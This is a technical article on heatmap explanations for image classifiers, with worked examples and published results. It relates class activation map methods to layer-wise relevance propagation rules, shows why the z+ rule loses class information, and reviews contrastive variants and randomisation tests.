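$$\sum_k \alpha_kA_k(i,j), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{R_k}{Z\,F_k}.$$

It is a class activation map with different channel weights. For the two-channel example, the rules give the following results.

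| Rule in the dense layer | Channel weights | Map (top row; bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.75, −0.25 | 3, −0.5; −0.5, −1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.375, −0.125 | 1.5, −0.25; −0.25, −0.5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.375, −0.0625 | 1.5, −0.125; −0.125, −0.25 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.5, −0.125 | 2, −0.25; −0.25, −0.5 |
| z+ | 0.25, 0 | 1, 0; 0, 0 |

In this example, LRP-ε halves every relevance value, so its heatmap matches the CAM heatmap after rescaling. The match is exact only if ε is used in the dense layer alone. If the software also adds ε to the pooling denominators, channel $k$ keeps only the fraction $F_k/(F_k+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance, where $F_k$ is its denominator before ε is added, so weakly active channels lose more. With ε = 1, the first channel would keep half of its relevance and the second two thirds. At the tiny values of ε normally used, the difference would not be visible.

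Compared with CAM, LRP-γ multiplies the weight of evidence against the class, relative to evidence for it, by $1/(1+\gamma)$, so its map lies between those of CAM and the z+ rule. LRP-αβ also scales positively and negatively weighted channels by different factors.

The z+ rule sets the negative channel weights to zero, so up to scale it produces the same map as Bae and colleagues' weighting of CAM and as Grad-CAM with positive gradients. The scale depends on the relevance value z+ starts from. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, start from the sum of the positive contributions, which is 3 in the example, instead of the class score $S$. The top-left cell then gets 3, a quarter of its value in the CAM map without negative weights. Starting from this sum also avoids giving negative relevance to the channels that supported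 the class when $S$ is negative.

The result of the z+ rule also depends on whether the network is written with the pooling layer or the dense layer first. Take two channels with two cells each, $A_1 = (4, 1)$ and $A_2 = (0, 4)$, and weights of 3 and −1. CAM's map is $(12, -1)$ and the score is 5.5. In the usual order, with pooling first, z+ drops channel 2 and divides 5.5 in proportion to channel 1, which gives $(4.4, 1.1)$. If the dense layer comes first, as a one-by-one convolution, z+ drops the second cell because its total is negative, and gives $(5.5, 0)$. Apart from scale, this is CAM's map after the final ReLU that Grad-CAM applies. LRP-0 gives $(6, -0.5)$ in both orders. In this example, the z+ rule violates implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Fu and colleagues list this requirement among the accepted axioms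 for heatmaps.

### LRP-0 as gradient times activation

CAM's head is linear, which makes the algebra short. VGG-16 has three dense layers with ReLUs between them, and for such heads a more general result is necessary. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP-0 gives every neuron $j$ in every layer the relevance

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}.$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed this by following relevance through two successive layers and cancelling the activations between them. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved it by induction, starting at the output and working down.

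At the output neuron the relevance is $S$ and the gradient of $S$ with respect to itself is 1, so the formula holds. Suppose it also holds for the neurons $k$ of some layer. Putting their relevance into LRP-0 gives, for a neuron $j$ in the layer below,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,a_k\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k} = a_j\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k}.$$

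The ratio $a_k/z_k$ is 1 if neuron $k$ is active, since then $a_k = z_k$, and 0 if it is inactive, since then $a_k = 0$. These are the slopes of the ReLU, so $w_{jk}a_k/z_k$ is the derivative of $a_k$ with respect to $a_j$. The sum is then $\partial S/\partial a_j$ by the chain rule, so the formula holds one layer further down. The proof also covers max pooling as long as the largest activation in each window gets all the relevance, because it also gets all the gradient.

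A small head shows the result at work. Take one channel with two cells, whose activations are $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,a_1+a_2-1) = 2, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,a_1-a_2) = 1, \qquad S = 2h_1 - h_2 = 3.$$

The hidden neurons have relevances of 4 and −1. The first passes 4 to $a_1$ and 2 to $a_2$, and the second passes −2 and 1, so the cells receive totals of 2 and 3. The gradients are $2-1 = 1$ for $a_1$ and $2+1 = 3$ for $a_2$. Multiplying each gradient by its cell's activation also gives 2 and 3.

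These values add up to 5 although the score is 3. The missing −2 went to the bias of −1 in the first hidden neuron. The proof requires each $z_k$ to include the bias, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. The bias of an active neuron then keeps

$$R_k\,\frac{b_k}{z_k} = b_k\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k},$$

and the sum of these amounts over all later layers is the term $\varepsilon$ in Fu and colleagues' equation for the class score. The part of the score that gradient times activation leaves unexplained is exactly the part that LRP-0 assigns to the biases. Fu and colleagues also released a script that checks their equation numerically for any image and class.

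Leaving the biases out of the denominators makes the relevances differ from gradient times activation, because each neuron's shares are multiplied by $z_k/(z_k-b_k)$, a factor that varies between neurons. In the small head, the first hidden neuron would divide its relevance of 4 in the ratio 2:1, and the cells would get 0.67 and 2.33. These values add up to the score, but their ratio is 2:7 instead of 2:3. In CAM's head, leaving out the biases changes only the scale.

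With hidden layers, LRP-ε also changes the ratios between the map's cells, not only their scale. It replaces the ReLU's slope of 1 with $z_k/(z_k+\varepsilon)$, which reduces the relevance that passes through weakly active neurons. With ε = 1 in both layers, the cells of the small head get 1.25 and 1.375, a ratio of 10:11.

For other activation functions $f$, Ancona and colleagues proved a more general version, in which $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope $f'(z)$. For the hyperbolic tangent, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$ and causes no problem. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio becomes very large when $z$ is near zero. In their tests with sigmoid and softplus networks, the relevance was concentrated on a few pixels and the heatmaps were meaningless. This problem doesn't affect the identity between CAM and LRP-0 because CAM's head contains no activation functions.

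### The later CAM methods as forms of LRP

HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and sums over channels. In a ReLU network, the result equals LRP-0 stopped at the chosen layer and summed over channels. Draelos and Carin nearly state this identity. They note that HiResCAM applied to the pixels would be gradient times input, and they cite the link between gradient times input and LRP. The identity does not require the last convolutional layer or a particular number of dense layers. It also explains why both methods fail in the saturated head.

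LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the activations. Since activations after a ReLU are never negative, this amounts to computing every $R_k(i,j)$ with LRP-0 and discarding the negative values before summing over channels. The z+ rule instead discards negative contributions at each neuron as it propagates relevance backward through the network.

XGrad-CAM's channel weight is $\sum A_kg_k / \sum A_k$, with both sums over locations. The numerator is the channel's total relevance under LRP-0. Multiplying the weight by $A_k(i,j)$ spreads this total in proportion to activation, as if the head began with an average pooling layer. In the small head, the channel's total of 5 splits into 3.33 and 1.67, so the first cell gets more relevance than the second, the reverse of their order under LRP-0.

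Fu and colleagues found that, for VGG-16 on ImageNet images, the total of XGrad-CAM's map differed from the class score by an average of 5.1 per cent of the score, compared with 30.3 per cent for Grad-CAM. XGrad-CAM's total is the same as LRP-0's, so the biases in VGG-16's head also absorb 5.1 per cent of the score on average under LRP-0, and HiResCAM's total must differ from the score by the same amount.

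Grad-CAM replaces the gradient at each location by its average over the channel, $\bar g_k$. The effect on the channel's total follows from the definition of covariance:

$$\sum_{i,j} g_k(i,j)A_k(i,j) = Z\,\big[\,\bar g_kF_k + \mathrm{cov}(g_k, A_k)\,\big].$$

Grad-CAM keeps the first term and omits the second. In the small head, the average gradient is 2, so the map is $(4, 2)$, which totals 6 instead of 5. The covariance is negative because the more active cell has the smaller gradient.

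If the gradient is the same at every location, the covariance is zero and Grad-CAM agrees with LRP-0 cell by cell. Global average pooling guarantees this however many dense layers come after it, since

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \frac1Z\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial F_k},$$

and the right-hand side contains no location. CAM itself has no weights to use when there are several dense layers, but Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM and LRP-0 still produce one and the same map. They come apart at the last convolutional layer when the head flattens the feature maps and gives different locations different weights.

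*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes how Grad-CAM can violate the dummy axiom when gradients vary across locations. The axiom requires that an input with no effect on the output get no credit. Suppose a head computes $S = 2a_1$, ignoring $a_2$, and both activations are 1. LRP-0 gives the two cells 2 and 0, while Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM give each cell 1.

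The remedy proposed there is to integrate the gradients along a path, much as Integrated Grad-CAM does. This reduces to LRP-0 in a ReLU head with no biases and a baseline of zero. Shrinking all activations by the same factor leaves the same neurons active, so the gradient is constant along the path. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with a reference of zero also coincides with LRP-0 when there are no biases. Biases make these methods differ, as in the saturated head.

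Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM differ greatly in conservation but performed similarly in two tests. Fu and colleagues masked the top 20 per cent of each VGG-16 heatmap, and the classifier's confidence fell by 46.9 per cent with Grad-CAM and 49.1 per cent with XGrad-CAM. In the other test, people saw heatmaps, sharpened with Guided Backpropagation, for photographs with objects of two classes and had to name the highlighted class. They were right about 71 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 70 per cent with XGrad-CAM. Because both methods give each channel's contribution the same spatial shape as its activations, these tests don't measure the harm from ignoring differences between locations.

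### Below the last convolutional layer

CAM adds up the channels and enlarges the resulting grid, whereas LRP keeps the separate values $R_k(i,j)$ and passes each through the filter that produced its channel.

Suppose one channel in a cell has a relevance of 3 and another has −2, and that the first channel's filters respond only to the left half of the patch beneath the cell and the second channel's only to the right half. CAM's value for the cell, after division by $Z$, is 1, and the enlarged heatmap colours the whole patch as mild evidence for the class. If there are no biases, LRP-0 gives 3 to the left half and −2 to the right half, which has the same total but separates the evidence for the class from the evidence against it.

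Yu and colleagues show that the downward pass through a convolutional layer is a convolution with the same filters mirrored. In the earlier example of a row of cells, the filter was $(1, 2)$ and the ratios of relevance to output were 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Sliding the mirrored filter $(2, 1)$ along those ratios, with zeros beyond both ends, gives 0.5, 2, 2.5 and 1, the same values as the matrix calculation. Going back through a ReLU sets the value to zero wherever the neuron was inactive, and the last step multiplies the result by the image. LRP-0 thus enlarges the coarse grid using the network's own filters and the image's pattern of active neurons, whereas interpolation uses the same procedure for every image.

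Only the first step of this pass, which uses the weights $w_k$, depends on the class. The steps below it are the same for "train" and "sheep". In a network with global average pooling, LRP-0 therefore gets its class sensitivity from the same weights as CAM. Whether the difference between classes remains at the pixels depends on the rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that it largely disappears under z+.

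The fractions by which LRP divides relevance depend on the weights and activations but not on the relevance itself, so the pixel heatmap is a sum of separate heatmaps, one for each cell of the last layer. Each shows which pixels that cell's CAM value came from, and these need not lie beneath the cell. Karjauv produced such heatmaps by starting LRP from the class score of a single cell, before the pooling. Dividing each heatmap by $Z$ and adding the results gives the ordinary LRP heatmap.

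The extra resolution is not always an improvement. At the pixel level, LRP-0 is gradient times input, which according to Draelos and Carin is too noisy to distinguish classes in practice. Multiplying by the image also makes the image's outlines appear in the heatmap, whether or not the classifier used them. Biases also leave part of the score unexplained, and Fu and colleagues found that this part grows large in shallow layers.

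Training can make the fine detail in LRP-0 heatmaps useful. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers so that their heatmaps matched outlined objects in PASCAL VOC. With only a few outlined images, down to one per class, the heatmaps scored up to 10 per cent higher in mean IoU than comparable U-Nets, the standard networks for outlining objects. The LRP-0 heatmap of a classifier without this training need not follow outlines.

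### Table of equivalences

The table applies to ReLU networks where LRP-0 includes biases in its denominators and each map is taken before any final ReLU. All LRP values are sums over channels at the layer where the CAM method operates. The last column shows whether each identity is published or follows from combining published formulas.

| Head | Method | Equivalent LRP setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
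| Average pooling, one dense layer | CAM, divided by $Z$ | LRP-0 | Published by Yu and colleagues except for the sum over channels |
| Average pooling, one dense layer | CAM without negative weights | z+, up to scale | Follows from the two definitions |
| Average pooling, one dense layer | Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM | LRP-0 | Agreement with CAM published by Selvaraju and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Draelos and Carin; the LRP reading follows |
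| Average pooling, several dense layers | Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM | LRP-0 | Follows from the chain rule and the result of Shrikumar and colleagues |
| Flattened, any number of dense layers | HiResCAM | LRP-0 | Follows from its definition and the result of Shrikumar and colleagues |
| Flattened, any number of dense layers | LayerCAM | LRP-0, dropping negative values before the sum | Follows in the same way |
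| Flattened, any number of dense layers | XGrad-CAM | Each channel's LRP-0 total, spread by activation | Follows from the weight formula of Fu and colleagues |
| Flattened, any number of dense layers | Grad-CAM | None, unless gradients are constant within each channel | Follows from the covariance formula |

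## Why dense and convolutional layers are given different rules

LRP can use a different rule in every layer, and most people who apply it to CNNs use several because no single rule works well throughout a deep network. LRP-0 gives noisy heatmaps, while the z+ rule gives clean ones that hardly change when the user asks about a different class.

A small network shows how LRP-0 can produce noise. Each layer has two neurons, and each neuron has a weight of 2 on the neuron directly below it and −1 on the other. If both inputs are 1, every neuron has an activation of 1. Under LRP-0, a relevance of 1 at one output neuron becomes 2 and −1 one layer down, 5 and −4 after two layers, and 41 and −40 after four. The relevances still sum to 1, but they are now large and opposite in sign.

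*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports that LRP-0 works well on shallow networks such as LeNet-5 but gives overly complicated maps on deeper ones because it follows a noisy gradient. LRP-ε with a small ε has the same weakness. When Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the quarter of the pixels that LRP-ε scored as most relevant, VGG-16 and VGG-19 classified about 2.5 per cent of the images correctly, the worst result of any LRP rule they compared.

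The z+ rule can produce nearly the same heatmap whichever class it is used to explain, which is easy to miss in a picture of a single object. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the rule to every layer except the first in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each image, they made one heatmap for each of the three most probable classes and one for a random set of ten classes from the top hundred. The four heatmaps were almost identical. In photographs of zebras and elephants, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals.

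### Why the z+ rule loses the class

The fractions by which z+ divides relevance in one layer form a matrix $Z$, with a column for each neuron above and a row for each neuron below. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. If $r$ is the relevance at the top of the network, the relevance at the bottom is

$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r.$$

The matrices are the same for every class, and only $r$ differs. Take a network in which every layer has the matrix

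$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.56 \\ 0.28 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^4 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.675 & 0.650 \\ 0.325 & 0.350 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose one class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and another class with all of it on the second. Their heatmaps are the two columns. After one layer, the second class still has most of its relevance on the second neuron. After two layers, both classes have most of their relevance on the first neuron, and after eight layers their values differ by less than 0.001. Both columns approach $(2/3, 1/3)$. A class that starts with a relevance of 3 ends with about $(2, 1)$, and one that starts with 6 ends with about $(4, 2)$, so their heatmaps look the same once software has rescaled them.

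A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has rank 1. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 as the number of matrices grows. The columns are like a fan of arrows. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a non-negative combination of the existing arrows, which lies between them, so the fan narrows. Negative entries allow an arrow to leave the fan, which is why LRP-0 does not have this convergence problem.

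The theorem excludes matrices that, in the limit, have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. The second exception applies to convolutions with one-by-one filters, which never mix locations. Columns for different locations therefore stay at right angles, and the convergence happens only among the channels at each location. Overlapping three-by-three filters also mix neighbouring locations, but more slowly than a dense layer does.

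A theorem about infinitely many layers gives little information about a network with sixteen, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The positive and non-negative chains converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications the columns were the same to within rounding error.

Gu and colleagues had proposed a different reason why the maps don't depend on the class. The same neurons are active and max pooling selects the same cells whichever class one explains, so relevance can reach only the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation because the same is true of LRP-0, whose maps do depend on the class.

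### Measuring the loss

Sixt and colleagues tested their result on 200 validation images for each of three networks: a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, VGG-16, and ResNet-50. They compared several LRP settings with other methods that change the rules of backpropagation, such as Guided Backpropagation.

One test compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. For the methods that converge, the structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1, the value for identical images. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. VGG-16's z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were indistinguishable by eye.

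They also ran the parameter randomisation test. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z+ map without changing its pattern, so they compared each new map with the original and its negative and kept the higher similarity. For the same methods, similarity stayed close to 1 even when convolutional layers had random weights.

The most direct test leaves the weights unchanged, propagates two random relevance vectors down from an upper layer, and measures the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the two maps are identical apart from scale. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths. Nearly all the methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The exceptions were LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, it converged too. Even in the six-layer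 network, the median cosine for z+ differed from 1 by less than a millionth.

LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged despite its negative entries. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier. Within this family of rules, then, using enough negative relevance to preserve class information also makes the maps noisy again.

### The composite rule

A composite rule uses LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a small ε, in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, usually with α = 1 or 2. The dense layers near the output make the final separation between classes, and there are few of them, so LRP-0 adds little noise. There are many convolutional layers, and LRP-αβ prevents noise from building up in them.

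The first layer often gets the $z^B$ rule or the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs. The flat rule would be useless in a dense layer because it would spread relevance over every input, but in a convolutional layer it spreads relevance only over the patch that the filter covers. Using it in more of the lower layers makes the map coarser. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that using it in all the convolutional and pooling layers gives a map very similar to CAM, with the flat rule replacing interpolation.

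Researchers compared composite rules with uniform ones on two networks, using about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC for CaffeNet and 50,000 from ImageNet for VGG-16. For each map, they calculated the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box. A large box collects a large share by chance, so they also multiplied the share by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area, which gives a uniform map a score of 1.

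| Rule | PASCAL VOC: share in box (%) | PASCAL VOC: adjusted for size | ImageNet: share in box (%) | ImageNet: adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 53.2 | 2.72 | 71.4 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 53.9 | 2.66 | 69.0 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 48.0 | 2.13 | 63.2 | 1.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 47.0 | 1.94 | 71.0 | 1.64 |
| z+ throughout | 40.3 | 1.49 | 69.9 | 1.61 |
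| Uniform map | 32.2 | 1.00 | 54.7 | 1.00 |

The table shows both halves of the dilemma. LRP-0 beat z+ on PASCAL VOC, where photographs often contain several classes and the network is fairly shallow, but z+ did better on ImageNet, where each picture has one labelled class and the network is deeper. The composite rule that used α = 2 and the flat rule had the highest size-adjusted score on both datasets. Its advantage over z+ on ImageNet came mainly from small objects. When the box covered at most a quarter of the picture, it placed 39.7 per cent of the relevance inside, against 30.6 per cent for z+. Over all ImageNet pictures, the composite rule with α = 1 placed a slightly smaller share of the relevance in the box than z+ did.

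These localisation scores measure faithfulness only if the networks rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did, especially for small objects. This makes the localisation scores more credible as evidence of faithfulness, although the networks may still have used some background.

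According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), a larger γ in LRP-γ makes explanations more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values, particularly in the lower layers. One can therefore reduce γ gradually from the input layers to the output layers instead of switching rules abruptly. For CNNs that classify text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports good results from LRP-ε alone, so the need for a composite rule depends on the network.

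### What the composite rule leaves unsolved

Sixt and colleagues also tested the composite rule and found that it only changes where the convergence starts. On VGG-16, the maps changed when they randomised the weights, but the dense layers mostly affected how strongly each region was highlighted, while the details within a region stayed the same.

Because z+ conserves relevance, one can work out what sets the strength of each region. Every column of a z+ matrix adds up to 1, so once the columns are equal, the result is that common column multiplied by the total relevance above. Suppose the convergence were complete among the channels of each cell in the last convolutional layer. The pixel map would then be

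$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\sum_k R_k(i,j),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is a pattern of pixels that does not depend on the class. With LRP-0 in the head and biases in its denominators, the inner sum is HiResCAM's value for the cell. With global average pooling and one dense layer, it is CAM's value divided by $Z$, the number of locations. In this limit, composite LRP gives a class activation map with a fixed texture filled in. Convergence in a real network is incomplete, so some of the fine detail may still depend on the class, but a sharp outline in a composite heatmap is weak evidence that the outline mattered for that particular class.

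ResNet-50 is a harder case because its only dense layer is the last one. Sixt and colleagues point out that global average pooling sends the same gradient vector to every location. The relevance still varies with the activations, as CAM's map does. But the layers just below the pooling work on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, which three successive 3 by 3 filters can span. The z+ rule therefore mixes locations as well as channels, and even the coarse differences between classes fade. The composite rule did not prevent this convergence on ResNet-50.

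### Starting from a contrast between classes

Another approach is to change the relevance at the output. Contrastive LRP (CLRP), which Gu and colleagues proposed, makes one heatmap for the chosen class and another for its opposite, then subtracts:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{opposite}}).$$

For "zebra", the opposite is "non-zebra". They modelled it either by dividing the zebra score equally among all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the last layer's weights for "zebra". Propagation is linear in the relevance, so the equal division amounts to a single backward pass that starts, for $N$ classes, with

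$$r_n = \begin{cases} S_c & n = c \\ -\dfrac{S_c}{N-1} & n \neq c. \end{cases}$$

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to the equal penalties. They give a toy network in which a neuron strongly supports the chosen class but also contributes to two others. The penalties cancel its relevance completely, and the map highlights the wrong input. Their own method, SGLRP, starts with the gradient of the softmax probability:

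$$r_n = \frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_n} = \begin{cases} P_c(1-P_c) & n = c \\ -P_cP_n & n \neq c. \end{cases}$$

If three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the starting values for explaining the most probable class are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The second most probable class gets three times the penalty of the third, whereas CLRP would penalise both equally. In both methods the starting values add up to zero.

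CLRP's maps separated zebras from elephants where ordinary LRP's did not, and its pointing accuracy was consistently higher. Gu and colleagues also covered a nine-by-nine-pixel patch of the image at each map's highest point and measured how much the network's output for the correct class fell. On AlexNet the average fall was 0.16 for LRP and about 0.21 for CLRP. On VGG-16 it was 0.37 for LRP, 0.38 and 0.39 for the two versions of CLRP, and 0.45 for Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation did best on VGG-16 even though its maps vary little with the class, so this test mostly measures how well a map finds the main object.

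Iwana and colleagues ran a better test of class sensitivity by explaining VGG-16's second most probable class, which often belongs to another object in the picture. Covering the highest point of the SGLRP map lowered that class's probability more than covering the highest point of any other method's map, at every patch size they tried. Covering the highest point of the ordinary LRP map raised the probability, presumably because the point lay on the main object. SGLRP did poorly when the object filled the picture or was an insignificant part of it.

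Sixt and colleagues argue that subtraction doesn't prevent the convergence. In the two-neuron example, a contrastive start of $(1, -1)$ becomes about $(0.026, -0.026)$ after four layers and $(0.0007, -0.0007)$ after eight. If the convergence were complete, both values would be zero, because the starting values add up to zero. A contrastive heatmap made with z+ therefore shows the small values left by incomplete convergence, and rescaling makes them look as strong as those in an ordinary map.

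As with Finer-CAM, subtraction removes evidence that the classes share. Suppose fur adds 4 to the scores of both "tiger cat" and "Persian cat", and stripes add 1 to "tiger cat" alone. The scores are 5 and 4, and a map of their difference shows only the stripes. Covering the fur would lower the "tiger cat" score from 5 to 1 but leave its lead over "Persian cat" unchanged. The contrastive map therefore explains reasonably well why the network ranked "tiger cat" above "Persian cat", but it explains the score of 5 poorly. Relevance-CAM, which takes its channel weights from LRP, also uses a contrastive start, so its maps have the same limitation.

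### Are randomisation tests fair to LRP?

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, several of whose authors helped develop LRP, defends the method against the weight-randomisation results. It compares these results with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. The test blurs the 30 regions ranked highest in a heatmap and records how far the prediction falls. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomisation test.

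Dense and convolutional layers are given different rules partly because noisy maps have an advantage in randomisation tests. Structural similarity contains the covariance between two maps as a factor, and this covariance is zero for independent noise.

Randomising the upper layers also cannot make every feature relevant. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake's surface, the upper layers can't use it. In an experiment with VGG-16, lake, skin and grass were irrelevant both before and after randomisation. Strong activations tend to stay important after randomisation. If two groups of activations are equally large, but one has values ten times those of the other and contributes positively to a neuron with random weights, the weaker group outweighs it only about 3 per cent of the time.

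Residual networks retain even more. When one convolutional layer in ResNet-34 was randomised, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original scores because the skip connection around that layer had not changed. LRP can separate the relevance that went through the randomised layer, which changed a great deal, from the larger part that went around it, which stayed almost the same. A faithful map of this network should therefore look much as it did before the layer was randomised.

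These arguments do little to defend z+. Its maps still came out nearly identical in two tests that left the weights and activations unchanged, one explaining a different class and the other propagating two random relevance vectors. This is compatible with its success in the occlusion test, because a method can find the main object in an ImageNet picture without distinguishing between classes.

### An account based on alignment with the image

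Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer another explanation of why these maps look so clear and survive randomisation. It covers z+, deep Taylor decomposition, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, a related method that discards small contributions. All four filter out negative terms as they work back from the output to the input.

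In a layer with random weights, an image activates the neurons whose weight vectors point roughly towards it. The sum of these vectors, each with a positive multiplier, also points towards the image. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough neurons and weights that favour no direction, the map of a one-layer network is approximately the image itself. They also prove, under further conditions, that relevance aligned with a layer's activations produces a map better aligned with the image, so the alignment can build up from layer to layer even when the weights are random. Trained weights produce maps that align less well with the image. For a photograph of a bird, the maps of a trained VGG-16 kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches, because the background did not activate the higher layers.

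They tested their account against the rank-1 result by deleting weights from VGG-16's upper layers instead of randomising them. In the dense layer they kept only 0.25 per cent of the input neurons. The maps lost much more of their content than under randomisation, so the methods are sensitive to some changes in the upper layers. But deleting most of the weights can produce columns that are zero or at right angles, which the rank-1 theorem excludes, so the experiment shows a limit to the theorem's scope but does not refute it.

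Another experiment bears on the claim that large activations keep the maps stable. Zheng and colleagues propagated relevance from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest tenth of those above zero. The two maps differed when propagation started from low layers but were the same when it started from high layers, so large activations cannot be the whole explanation. For z+, the rank-1 result also implies that the maps from high layers should match, since any starting relevance far enough from the pixels should lead to the same map.

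Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information in the image the network uses, not how much each pixel matters. If they are right, a z+ map can show that a network did not use the background, but not why the network predicted one class over another.

### How training the head changes the heatmap

The choice of rule is not the only thing in the head that affects a heatmap. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, show that two heads can give identical probabilities for every image and very different explanations. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class changes no probability:

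$$\frac{\exp(S_c + \Delta w \cdot F)}{\sum_n \exp(S_n + \Delta w \cdot F)} = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_n \exp(S_n)}.$$

The two-channel example had classes with weights of $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and both scores were 1. Adding $(0, 2)$ to each gives $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$. Both scores rise to 5, so both probabilities remain one half. But the first class's CAM map changes from

$$\begin{pmatrix} 12 & -2 \\ -2 & -4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{to}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

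and all the evidence against the class has become evidence for it. LRP-0 changes in the same way, since its map is CAM's divided by $Z$. A map of the difference between two class scores, such as Finer-CAM's, avoids the problem because $\Delta w$ cancels.

To measure the effect, Gairola and colleagues arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and calculated the share of each class's positive relevance that fell on its own picture. The LRP maps for two heads with the same softmax probabilities scored 65.7 and 11.9 per cent. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on those probabilities, so it does not favour either head.

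Their remedy is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Raising all the scores together then increases the loss for every class that is absent from the picture, so training favours weights specific to each class. They froze the rest of the network and trained only a new head with less than a tenth of the parameters. The maps became better localised and performed better when pixels were deleted, both for LRP and a wide range of other methods, and for networks with quite different pretraining. Heads with two or three layers improved localisation further, especially when built from B-cos layers, which are designed to be easier to interpret.

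## Using relevance as the channel weight

Relevance-CAM is a class activation map whose channel weights come from LRP. Lee, Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2021 in *Relevance-CAM* to get usable heatmaps from early layers, whose grids are finer. ResNet-50, for instance, has four groups of convolutional layers, called layer 1 to layer 4. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, their output grids are 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells wide, so a heatmap from layer 2 has 16 times as many cells as one from layer 4.

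### Shattered gradients

Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer, but its heatmaps get much worse in layers further from the output. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from the five stages of a VGG-16 with the object outlines in PASCAL VOC. The mean IoU was 25.3 per cent for the last stage, 14.0 for the fourth and 10.1 for the first.

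Lee and colleagues blame shattered gradients, a problem that Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues identified in deep ReLU networks in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). Balduzzi and colleagues built small networks with random weights that take one number as input and output another, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next.

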